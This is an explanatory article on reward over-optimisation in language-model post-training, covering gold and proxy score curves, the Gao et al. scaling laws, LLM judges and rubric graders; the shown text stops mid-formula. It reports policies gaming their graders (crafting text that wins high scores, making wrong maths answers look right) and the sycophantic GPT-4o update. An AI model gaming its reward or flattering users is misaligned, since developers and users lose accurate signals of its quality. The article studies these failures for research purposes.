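# Over-optimisation against LLM judges and rubric graders, measured by gold and proxy scores

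## What gold and proxy score curves measure

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and write well. In this second stage, called post-training, the model produces responses, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. For arithmetic or code, the grader can be a short program that checks the result. No such program exists for medical advice or a short story, so developers often use another language model as the grader. The model being trained is called the policy. The grader whose scores the policy learns to raise is called the training judge, or proxy, because its score stands in for the quality people want.

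According to Goodhart's law, a measure loses its value once people start aiming at it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in language models by scoring the same policies with a proxy grader and a larger "gold" grader, whose scores were not used to reward the policy. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Over-optimisation is the stage at which further optimisation raises the proxy score but lowers the gold score. Reward hacking is a broader term for any gain in reward that comes from errors or gaps in the reward rather than from doing the task better.

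In *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training, Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy earns high proxy scores even on new prompts, but the proxy doesn't fully capture the quality it is meant to measure. His example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI shipped on 25 April 2025 and withdrew three days later, after the model started endorsing almost anything users told it. The training run had looked healthy, offline benchmarks were good, and users in A/B tests preferred the new version. Expert testers had complained that it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy.

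### The graders

A scalar reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number. It learns from pairs of responses in which the better one is labelled. The number has no natural zero, since adding a constant to every score changes no comparison.

An LLM judge generates its assessment as text, in a format that varies. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), judges score each response with a whole number from 0 to 9, and the reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), the trained judges read two stories and answer A or B. Reasoning judges write out a chain of thought before the verdict, while answer-only judges give the verdict directly.

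A rubric grader checks a response against a list of weighted criteria that a person or a model has written for that prompt. One criterion might be whether an answer about chest pain tells the reader when to call an ambulance. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is roughly the weighted share that the response meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) has the grader mark the whole list in one call and briefly explain each mark. Researchers can therefore see which criteria a policy gained on, which a single overall score would not show.

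### How scores change the policy

Most of the recent experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, eight in the runs of Liu and colleagues, and the judge scores them all. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes responses that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Only score differences within the group affect training, so it makes no difference if the judge overrates every response equally. If the judge overrates responses with tidy bullet points, however, the policy learns to write them.

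Online DPO (direct preference optimisation) only needs the judge to choose between two responses. The policy generates a new pair, the judge picks the better response, and the update raises that response's probability relative to the other's, with a frozen reference model as the baseline. Raychev and colleagues showed each pair to the judge in both orders and discarded the pair if the judge chose a different response each time. Because the pairs always come from the current policy, they become less and less like the responses the judge was trained on.

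Best-of-n leaves the model's weights alone. The policy writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. A larger n means more optimisation.

Researchers use KL divergence to measure how far any of these methods has moved a policy. For each response sampled from the trained policy, they take the natural logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy, then average the results. The average is measured in nats and is zero for an unchanged policy. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculate KL divergence from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 nats for a thousand samples and about 10 for sixty thousand. In reinforcement learning, researchers have to estimate it from sampled responses.

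### Where the gold score comes from

Human ratings are the obvious reference for a gold curve, but every checkpoint needs a great many of them, so researchers have used cheaper substitutes. What the gold curve measures depends on which substitute they used.

The first approach is to treat a large model's scores as the gold standard. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold grader, had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Liu and colleagues did the same with LLM judges. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate labels from the open model gpt-oss-120b, then used gpt-oss-120b to regrade the policies trained with those smaller judges. Because the proxy learns from the gold grader's own labels, a divergence between their scores shows how the imitation fails under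 optimisation pressure. Experimenters can also change the proxy's size while keeping the gold grader fixed.

This design doesn't test whether the gold grader judges quality well. Gao and colleagues say that it misses the mismatch between the labels and what humans intend. The gold grader of Raychev and colleagues agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. That is some evidence that it grades human-written stories well, but very little evidence that it can grade a policy's output after hundreds of training steps. Their gold grader and proxies also all come from the Qwen3 model family and may share its biases. Anthropic tried a variant, described by Lambert, that trained two preference models of equal size on separate halves of the human data and used one for the reward and the other as a check. This can detect errors peculiar to one half of the data, but not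 errors present in both.

A second approach keeps the judges developers already use for training and has stronger models regrade the responses. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies against a single rubric grader, then had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade the same responses. Because the prompts, criteria and weights are identical, any difference in reward comes from the grader. They call the panel a stronger reference and "not ground truth". Its members matched the marks of medical and science experts with macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3 (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 100), about as well as human graders match one another on comparable benchmarks. This method misses errors that the panel shares with the training judge and any quality that the rubric doesn't mention. It is also expensive. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026)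 used one stronger model from a different family instead of a panel, but it still cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so they ran it only once every 20 training steps.

When a task has known answers, the gold score can be accuracy, which doesn't depend on a grader's judgement. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained policies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with rewards from a judge that never saw the correct answers. A separate exact-match check, not used in the reward, measured accuracy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used the same problems and added a control run in which the correct answers determined the reward. In that run, a policy of 1.5 billion parameters gained 5.4 percentage points in accuracy. It had made no detectable gain under the LLM judges, so the problem was the judge reward and not the training recipe.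 A policy of 0.5 billion parameters made no detectable gain with either reward, so its lack of improvement can't be attributed to the judge.

Even gold scores from an answer checker contain some errors. Wang inspected 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the checker had marked wrong, and found that the checker had misread 5.7% of them. A larger limitation is that answer checkers exist only for tasks with a reference answer, as Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) observe in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Developers use LLM judges mostly for tasks without one, and applying a result from school arithmetic to medical advice requires an argument beyond the arithmetic results themselves.

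Two common checks can be mistaken for gold scores. The first is a validation curve from the training judge itself. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), training and validation reward rose together, which suggests that the gains extend to new prompts. But the same judge produced both curves, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no independent check on it. The second is static agreement, which measures how closely a judge matches a reference on a fixed set of responses. The online DPO judge for the open model *Apertus 1.5* (2026) was chosen by its accuracy on three such benchmarks and its cost. This is a sensible way to filter judges, but Liu and colleagues found that static agreement did not accurately reflect how their judges performed once a policy was training against them.

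### Reading the two curves

The vertical axis shows the two scores, and the horizontal axis shows the amount of optimisation. Training steps are the simplest measure of optimisation and match what a developer sees, but a step in one run may move the policy much further than a step in another. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. Gao and colleagues plot scores against the square root of KL, because KL grows like a squared distance and the proxy curve is then close to a straight line. They write their formulas for the gold score in the same unit. They also warn against using KL to compare methods, because reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and a policy can drift in ways that affect neither score. The two methods look much more alike when the horizontal axis shows the proxy score.

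Here is an invented example. Both graders score four checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) from 0 to 10 on the same prompts.

| Checkpoint (invented data) | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before training | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 6.2 (peak) | 0.8 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 3.5 | 5.4 |

The gold score peaks at checkpoint 2. By checkpoint 3 it has fallen by 0.2, which could be noise, but the gap between the proxy and gold scores has tripled. In the last interval, the gold score falls by 2.5 points while the proxy score rises by only 0.4.

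The training log contains only the second column (5.0, 7.0, 8.5, 8.9). These scores rise quickly and then slow down, as they would if the responses kept getting better until little was left to improve. Nothing in them distinguishes checkpoint 2. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest training score will choose the fourth, which the gold grader rates 1.5 points below the untrained policy. Real logs have the same defect. In all four main runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the training grader's reward was highest at the last checkpoint or within one evaluation of it, even where the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

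The peak gold score is the largest of many noisy measurements, so it overstates the run's performance. Wang took the best of 20 to 25 evaluations on 200 problems each, and the largest average gain he found under any judge was only about one standard error. The peak also doesn't show where a run ends up. One policy in Raychev and colleagues' experiments reached a gold rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460.

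Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between proxy and gold scores as how far the policy's actual reward falls short of the reward the proxy predicts. This requires a common scale, so they shifted every reward model to give the starting policy a score of zero, then rescaled. When the correct answers are known, both scores are already on the same scale, and the gap is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. In other settings, the size of the gap can be meaningless. Raychev and colleagues use Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses, and fit them separately for each grader, so a policy rated 900 on both scales doesn't show that the graders agree.

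Yang and colleagues interpret the direction of the curves, not the size of the gap between them. A judge that is always too lenient by the same amount shifts its whole curve without changing its shape. In the invented run, subtracting one point from every proxy score gives 4.0, 6.0, 7.5, 7.9, which still rises while gold falls. This argument covers only a fixed bias, though. If a gold grader's errors change as the policy's style changes, they could change the shape of the gold curve, so Yang and colleagues also examined which criteria the training judge was over-crediting.

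### The shapes that occur

Training on a judge's scores does not always lead to reward hacking. Agnihotri and Kapoor checked a judge-rewarded policy against reference answers and saw no sign of it during the run. When gold and proxy curves do diverge, the pattern varies.

The gold score rises and then falls in the runs of Gao and colleagues, and it does the same with text-generating graders. In a medical run by Yang and colleagues, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gold score also eventually declined for policies that Liu and colleagues trained against answer-only judges.

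The gold score can level off instead of falling. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a comparatively weak model, as the rubric grader, the reward it gave rose steeply, while the panel's gold score rose slightly and then stayed about level.

Sometimes the gold score never rises. In Zhou's main experiment, where the policy had to answer without showing its reasoning, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. A judge without the correct answer can only assess whether a solution looks right, and the policy's wrong solutions came to look right more often. Wang found that accuracy stayed flat or fell under his judges. He declines to call this over-optimisation in the sense of Gao and colleagues, because in their account optimising against the proxy first raises the gold score and then lowers it.

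The oddest shape is a gold score that rises late. Liu and colleagues saw this when they used reasoning judges. Scores improved slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then climbed rapidly under both the training judge and the gold grader. When they read the responses, they found that the policy had learned to produce text that both graders wrongly scored highly, even though its curve looked like the best result on the plot.

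## The scaling laws found for scalar reward models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation against scalar reward models, then the usual graders in post-training. They found that the gold score follows a formula with two coefficients, which change smoothly as the proxy reward model gets larger. Researchers who study LLM judges still use these curves as the standard of comparison.

### The experiment

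The prompts were a broad mix of instructions from OpenAI's set-up for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. All the models came from the GPT-3 family. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned to imitate responses written by people. The gold grader was InstructGPT's reward model.

The gold grader labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as the better. Gao and colleagues also tried choosing the labels at random, with probabilities based on the gold scores, but the results were noisier. They trained the proxies on 90,000 pairs and set aside the other 10,000 for checking. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because these did little better than guessing. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold grader is much larger than the proxies in this design because human preferences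 are too complex for a model of limited size to capture, and a small model imitating a large one has the same problem.

The researchers then optimised against each proxy in two ways, with best-of-n and with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

The curves are smooth only because they average over many prompts. On a single prompt the gold score fluctuates, as it did for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

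| Responses to choose from | The proxy's choice | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold grader preferred the pothole to the sponge, which is the usual answer to the riddle.

### The formulas

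Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The gold score R is zero for the starting policy, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold grader's scores. The two formulas are:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets how quickly the gold score climbs early on, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink as the policy moves away from its starting point. The researchers fit α and β separately for each method, so their values differ between the formulas. They chose the formulas by testing different shapes on their data, not by deriving them from a theory. The second formula must be wrong very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the new formula extrapolated much worse. A power law also fixes it but needs a third coefficient.

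The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, can be derived from the ranks of the responses. Let u be a response's rank by proxy score among all possible responses to a prompt, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under the starting policy, every rank is equally likely. Best-of-n selects a sample of rank u only if the other n − 1 samples all rank below it, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n samples could be the one selected, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of rank u by nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the selected responses, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula.

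The calculation assumes that the samples all differ and never tie. If a policy gives almost the same answer every time, taking more samples hardly changes the output, and the true KL is smaller than the calculated value. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) therefore treats the expression as an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a closer estimate that uses the probabilities of the chosen responses.

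### Where the gold score peaks

The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the score there is α²/(4β). (One caption in Gao and colleagues' paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the score there is βd.

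The table below uses invented coefficients to show both shapes. Because the coefficients are invented, the relative heights of the two columns mean nothing.

| KL (nats) | d | Best-of-n gold score (α = 1, β = 0.25) | Reinforcement learning gold score (α = 1, β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.45 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.47 | −0.53 | 1.79 (peak) |
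| 40 | 6.32 | −3.68 | 1.66 |

With best-of-n, six samples give about 1 nat and three quarters of the peak gain, while reaching the peak at 4 nats takes about 150 samples. The last two rows of that column would not occur in practice, since 20 nats requires more than a billion samples.

The reinforcement learning curve has a much flatter top. Between 10 and 40 nats the gold score stays within 0.13 of its maximum, so with a noisy evaluation the measured peak could fall almost anywhere in that range. The gold score doesn't fall back to zero until about 148 nats.

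Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment out to n = 60,000 and found that the formula predicted the new gold scores well. They tested the reinforcement learning formula less strictly. They fit it to the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen complete curves when they chose its shape.

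The proxy score was harder to fit. A straight line in d predicted it poorly, and the fits were too low at large distances. The laws therefore describe the gold score, which a developer normally can't see, and estimating α and β requires paying for gold scores first.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave better gold scores. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly with the proxy's parameter count, roughly in proportion to its logarithm. For reinforcement learning, the same α worked for every proxy size, while β fell as the proxy grew.

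A small fall in β has a large effect because β appears in an exponent. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises the peak score from 1.79 to 2.24. A small error in estimating β therefore puts the predicted peak far from the true one.

Training the proxy on more data also helped, but α and β did not change as regularly with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and optimising against them achieved little. The number of different comparisons mattered more than the number of training steps. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on this task (lower is better). One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes through the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655 and also led to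 substantially better gold scores after optimisation.

Past the threshold, larger proxies generally improved faster, but they didn't reach it with noticeably less data. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues say that this second result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artefact of the set-up. This caveat doesn't apply to their separate findings about policy size.

Those findings come from only two policies, of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimisation. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although one might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's weak points sooner. The researchers hypothesise that a larger policy is just a better model of the human-written responses it started from, and gets no better at optimising against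 the proxy.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites this result to justify running its experiments on a policy of only 410 million parameters. But the result comes from only two policies, which is weak evidence for a general rule, and the researchers who found it say that a closer look might reveal trends they missed. Among the policies that Raychev and colleagues trained with reasoning judges, the largest peaked earliest, though they measured this in training steps rather than KL.

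### The KL penalty

A common safeguard against over-optimisation is to subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, so that moving further raises the total only if the proxy score rises by more than the penalty. Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with several strengths of this penalty, using a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters. At any given KL, the gold score was about the same for every strength. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller KL, which had the same effect as stopping the run early.

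The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL without a matching rise in the gold score. This widened the gap between the two, so the researchers switched the penalty off in all their other runs. They warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO's own limit on each update seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty tied to the starting policy, but they did not know why.

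Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy during the run. Suppose a developer splits a run of total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new proxy on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.48, four stages would add about 2.5 to a score of 1.8. This gain is implausibly large, and the formula gives a larger one for every further split because its slope is infinite at the start of each stage. Gao and colleagues expect the estimate to fail once the stages become too short.

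### Why the gold score falls

The simplest explanation for the gap between proxy and gold scores is random error. Suppose each response's proxy score is its gold score plus independent noise. A response with a very high proxy score is then probably good, but noise probably raised its score too, so its gold score will on average be lower than its proxy score. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and Manheim and Garrabrant call it regressional Goodhart in their taxonomy of Goodhart effects.

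If gold scores and noise both follow normal distributions, the expected gold score can be written exactly:

expected gold score = average gold score + (proxy score − average proxy score) × V/(V + W)

Here V is the variance of the gold scores and W is the variance of the noise. When the two are equal, a response with a proxy score 2 points above average has an expected gold score 1 point above average. Doubling the noise variance lowers that to two thirds of a point. However large the noise becomes, the fraction V/(V + W) stays above zero, so noise of this kind reduces the gain from optimisation but can't make the expected gold score fall as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or something else was going on.

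*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines other distributions, again modelling the proxy score as true quality plus an independent error. If extreme errors are rare enough (a light-tailed distribution), selecting for ever higher proxy scores keeps raising true quality, without limit if quality has no ceiling. With a heavy-tailed distribution, where extreme errors are more common, a huge proxy score most likely comes from one huge error on an ordinary response. Average quality then drifts back to where it began, so even errors that are independent of quality can make it rise and then fall.

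Heavy-tailed error probably doesn't explain the results of Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Also, with independent noise of any shape, a better response is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one, so selection can't push average quality below its starting level. Both of Gao and colleagues' formulas eventually go below zero, which requires the proxy's errors to depend on what the responses are like.

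Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because the proxy has to score responses unlike those it was trained on, which the taxonomy calls extremal Goodhart. In their example, if longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the proxy learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers longer than any in those pairs, and the proxy keeps rewarding extra length even where it doesn't help or does harm. On this reading, β mostly measures how badly the proxy scores unfamiliar responses, and β falls with proxy size because larger proxies score them better. Random error appears instead as the difference between α and the steeper slope of the proxy score. This is an interpretation of the fitted coefficients, and the experiments did not separate the two causes.

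The taxonomy also includes the case where a policy deliberately manipulates its grader. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and that their scaling laws might not hold for models that could.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods train a policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no new responses. The best known is DPO in its original, offline form. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too, even though the policy has no separate reward model to exploit.

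"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" reports experiments on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts on about 92,000 preference pairs. The experiments compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions, at seven settings of the coefficient that controls how far the policy may move from the starting model. The gold score was the model's win rate, meaning the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred its summary to the human-written one in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the starting model increased. Policies allowed to move far often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

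Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates surprisingly well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL, fitted about as well and is essentially the best-of-n formula. The data therefore support using the square root of KL on the horizontal axis more than they support the logarithm in the formula.

Model size mattered more than it had for Gao and colleagues. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the 6.9-billion-parameter model and began to over-optimise almost at once. The larger model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none. The two results may be compatible. In direct alignment the policy is also the reward model, because DPO treats the change in a response's log-probability as that response's reward. Enlarging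 the policy therefore enlarges the grader, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger graders are less prone to over-optimisation.

A toy case from the same paper shows how training can go wrong with no separate proxy. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with either. The DPO loss depends only on the balance between A and B, so a policy that splits its answers evenly between them has the lowest possible loss, but so does a policy that always answers C. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of all possible responses, so there are many uncompared responses like C that a policy could end up giving. Rafailov and colleagues also found that, for policies trained with DPO and SLiC, accuracy at picking the preferred response in a pair had little or no relation to win rate.

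### How far more data can raise the peak

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use, the best achievable gold score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

They derive this from a simple model in which the gold scores of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. The gain over the starting policy then has two ceilings:

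- A policy that moves K nats from its starting point can raise the average of a normal variable by at most σ√(2K).
- M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The policy knows nothing about the others, so at best it finds the top response among those 2pM. The average score of the highest of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, which makes this ceiling about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

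The lower of the two ceilings applies. When K is small, the gold score grows with √K, which is d, in agreement with the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the policy has used all the information in the comparisons, and moving further brings no benefit. A developer with more data can therefore let the policy move further, but the gains are small. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the data ceiling by only about 40% if p is close to 1.

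The formula describes how high the gold score could rise with a well-made proxy. Its curve levels off but never falls, so it can't replace α and β in describing how the gold score declines.

To test it, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold grader and trained scalar proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score for each proxy. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

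The evidence for the square root is weaker than those figures suggest, because plain log M explained 99.0%. With noise added to the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The square root fitted the larger proxies better, and with noise-free labels the difference was statistically significant. It is fairly safe to say that the peak grows very slowly with the amount of data, as some function of log M. The fit also runs smoothly down to 600 comparisons, far fewer than Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to learn anything, though the newer proxies started from much stronger pretrained models.

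Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to a thousand in the largest. The gains from a larger M could therefore come from the greater variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. The experiments also used the best n for each proxy, so they did not test where the limit switches from K to log M. The researchers optimised only by selecting or reweighting responses from a fixed model, and they leave trained policies and human preferences to future work.

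## How the size of the judge changes the curve

Gao and colleagues found that optimising against larger scalar reward models gave higher gold scores. Two 2026 studies ran similar experiments with LLM judges of several sizes. Larger answer-only judges produced better policies in both studies, but in one, every policy's gold score still collapsed. Both studies also trained reasoning judges, which behaved differently.

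### Judges that score from 0 to 9

Liu and colleagues took their data from the preference dataset released with Tulu 3, an open recipe for post-training, in which each entry has a prompt and two responses. They used 100,000 entries with responses from a pool of different models and left out those written by a version of Llama-3.1-8B, so that the judges would work on more than one model's style. The gold grader, gpt-oss-120b, scored the responses from 0 to 9, and about 164,000 training examples remained after filtering. The researchers did not use a Qwen3 model as the gold grader because all their judges were Qwen3 models and might have shared its biases.

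The grading instructions prioritise following the user's request, then helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. In early tests, policies had started producing text crafted to win a high score, so Liu and colleagues added an instruction to check for such text and treat any response containing it as very poor.

They then trained Qwen3 models of four sizes to output the gold score directly, with no reasoning. The table gives each model's agreement with the gold grader on 738 held-out examples, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Large differences between two scores lower alpha more than small ones.

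| Judge size (parameters) | Agreement before training | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 8.08 | 83.47 |
| 4 billion | 43.99 | 87.00 |
| 8 billion | 46.29 | 87.83 |
| 14 billion | 41.73 | 87.82 |

Training mattered far more than size. The smallest judge, once trained, had twice the agreement of the largest untrained judge. Among the trained judges, the top three were within a point of each other, and the two largest were tied. Anyone choosing a judge by static agreement would have no reason to prefer one with 14 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

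Liu and colleagues initialised the policies from three post-trained models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained each with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 prompts that they had not used to train the judges. The reward was the judge's expected score, which is the average of its possible scores weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a judge gives one response a 70% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8, and gives another a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, so a reward based only on that score would be the same for both. But their expected scores are 7.3 and 6.9, and GRPO can learn from that difference.

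GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so the size of the reward differences hardly matters. Eight responses with rewards between 8.95 and 8.99 can change the policy about as much as eight with rewards between 5 and 9. Training therefore keeps changing the policy even near the top score, based on whatever small differences remain in the judge's scores, whether or not they reflect quality.

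Most of the policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge on held-out test prompts. The gold grader's scores showed severe reward hacking in every policy by the end of training, whichever of the four judges had trained it. Larger judges generally delayed the fall in gold score and led to a higher peak. Liu and colleagues published the gold scores only as curves, so the benefit of each increase in size is hard to quantify. The axis for those curves stops at 7, so even the policies' best gold scores were roughly two points below the score that most of them finally got from the training judge.

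The collapse occurred even with the largest judge, which had more parameters than any of the three policies, and adding a KL penalty to runs with this judge didn't prevent it. The warning about manipulative text didn't prevent it either, perhaps because few of the responses used to train the judges contained such text. There were probably few because none of the responses came from a policy trained against these judges.

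The static test also gave little indication of how the judges would perform in training. Gold scores rose, peaked and then collapsed both for the policy trained by a judge with an agreement of 87.82 and for the one trained by a judge with 83.47. The test measures agreement on responses like those in the training data, but by the end of a run the policy produces different kinds of responses. Gao and colleagues' explanation for scalar reward models is that larger proxies do better because they score unfamiliar responses more accurately. That explanation would also be consistent with a larger judge delaying the collapse without preventing it.

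### Giving the judge a rubric

A judge might be harder to fool if it knew what a good answer to each prompt should contain. To test this, Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b read each prompt and the grading rules, then write a numbered list of criteria. The 14-billion-parameter judge received this list both when it was trained to reproduce the gold scores and when it graded the policy. It still gave one overall score from 0 to 9, whereas a rubric grader would mark each criterion separately.

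On the static test, the criteria raised the untrained model's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90 and the trained judge's from 87.82 to 89.72. The latter was the highest agreement of any judge in the study that scored on a 0-to-9 scale, including the reasoning judges. The policies still hacked the trained judge with the criteria, earning high scores from it while their gold scores fell, much as they had without the criteria.

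A rubric of this kind gives the judge more information about the prompt but doesn't make it better at evaluating the response. The gold grader wrote each rubric before seeing any response, so the rubric could describe a good answer but not the particular tricks a policy would find. The 14-billion-parameter model still had to distinguish good answers on its own from ones that only resembled them. The experiment doesn't test rubrics that researchers revise during training, or graders that must justify a mark on every criterion.

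### Judges that choose between two stories

Raychev and colleagues ran their sweep on short stories, using judges that compare two stories instead of scoring one. They trained their gold grader, Qwen3-32B, on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the right answer. They then used it to relabel about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and trained Qwen3 judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the new labels. The training data for the gold grader and the judges included each pair in both orders, to reduce any bias towards the story that came first.

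The policies were Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers tested eight of the 20 possible combinations of judge and policy, pairing the 4-billion-parameter policy with each of the five judges and the 4-billion-parameter judge with each of the four policies. At every step of online DPO, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts and the judge chose between them. The main runs lasted about 460 steps, or roughly one pass through 90,000 prompts. Every ten steps, the researchers saved the policy's stories for a fixed set of validation prompts.

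In this kind of training, the judge labels the pairs and also affects which pairs the policy learns from, because the researchers discard a pair when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the stories. Two judges that are inconsistent on different pairs therefore produce different training data.

Even on the same pairs, two judges with equal accuracy can have different effects. Take a pair in which the gold grader prefers the first story. Let Δ be the increase in the log-probability of that story since the frozen reference model, minus the increase for the other story. Under DPO, the loss for each verdict is:

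Judge agrees with the gold grader: −log σ(βΔ)

Judge disagrees: −log σ(−βΔ)

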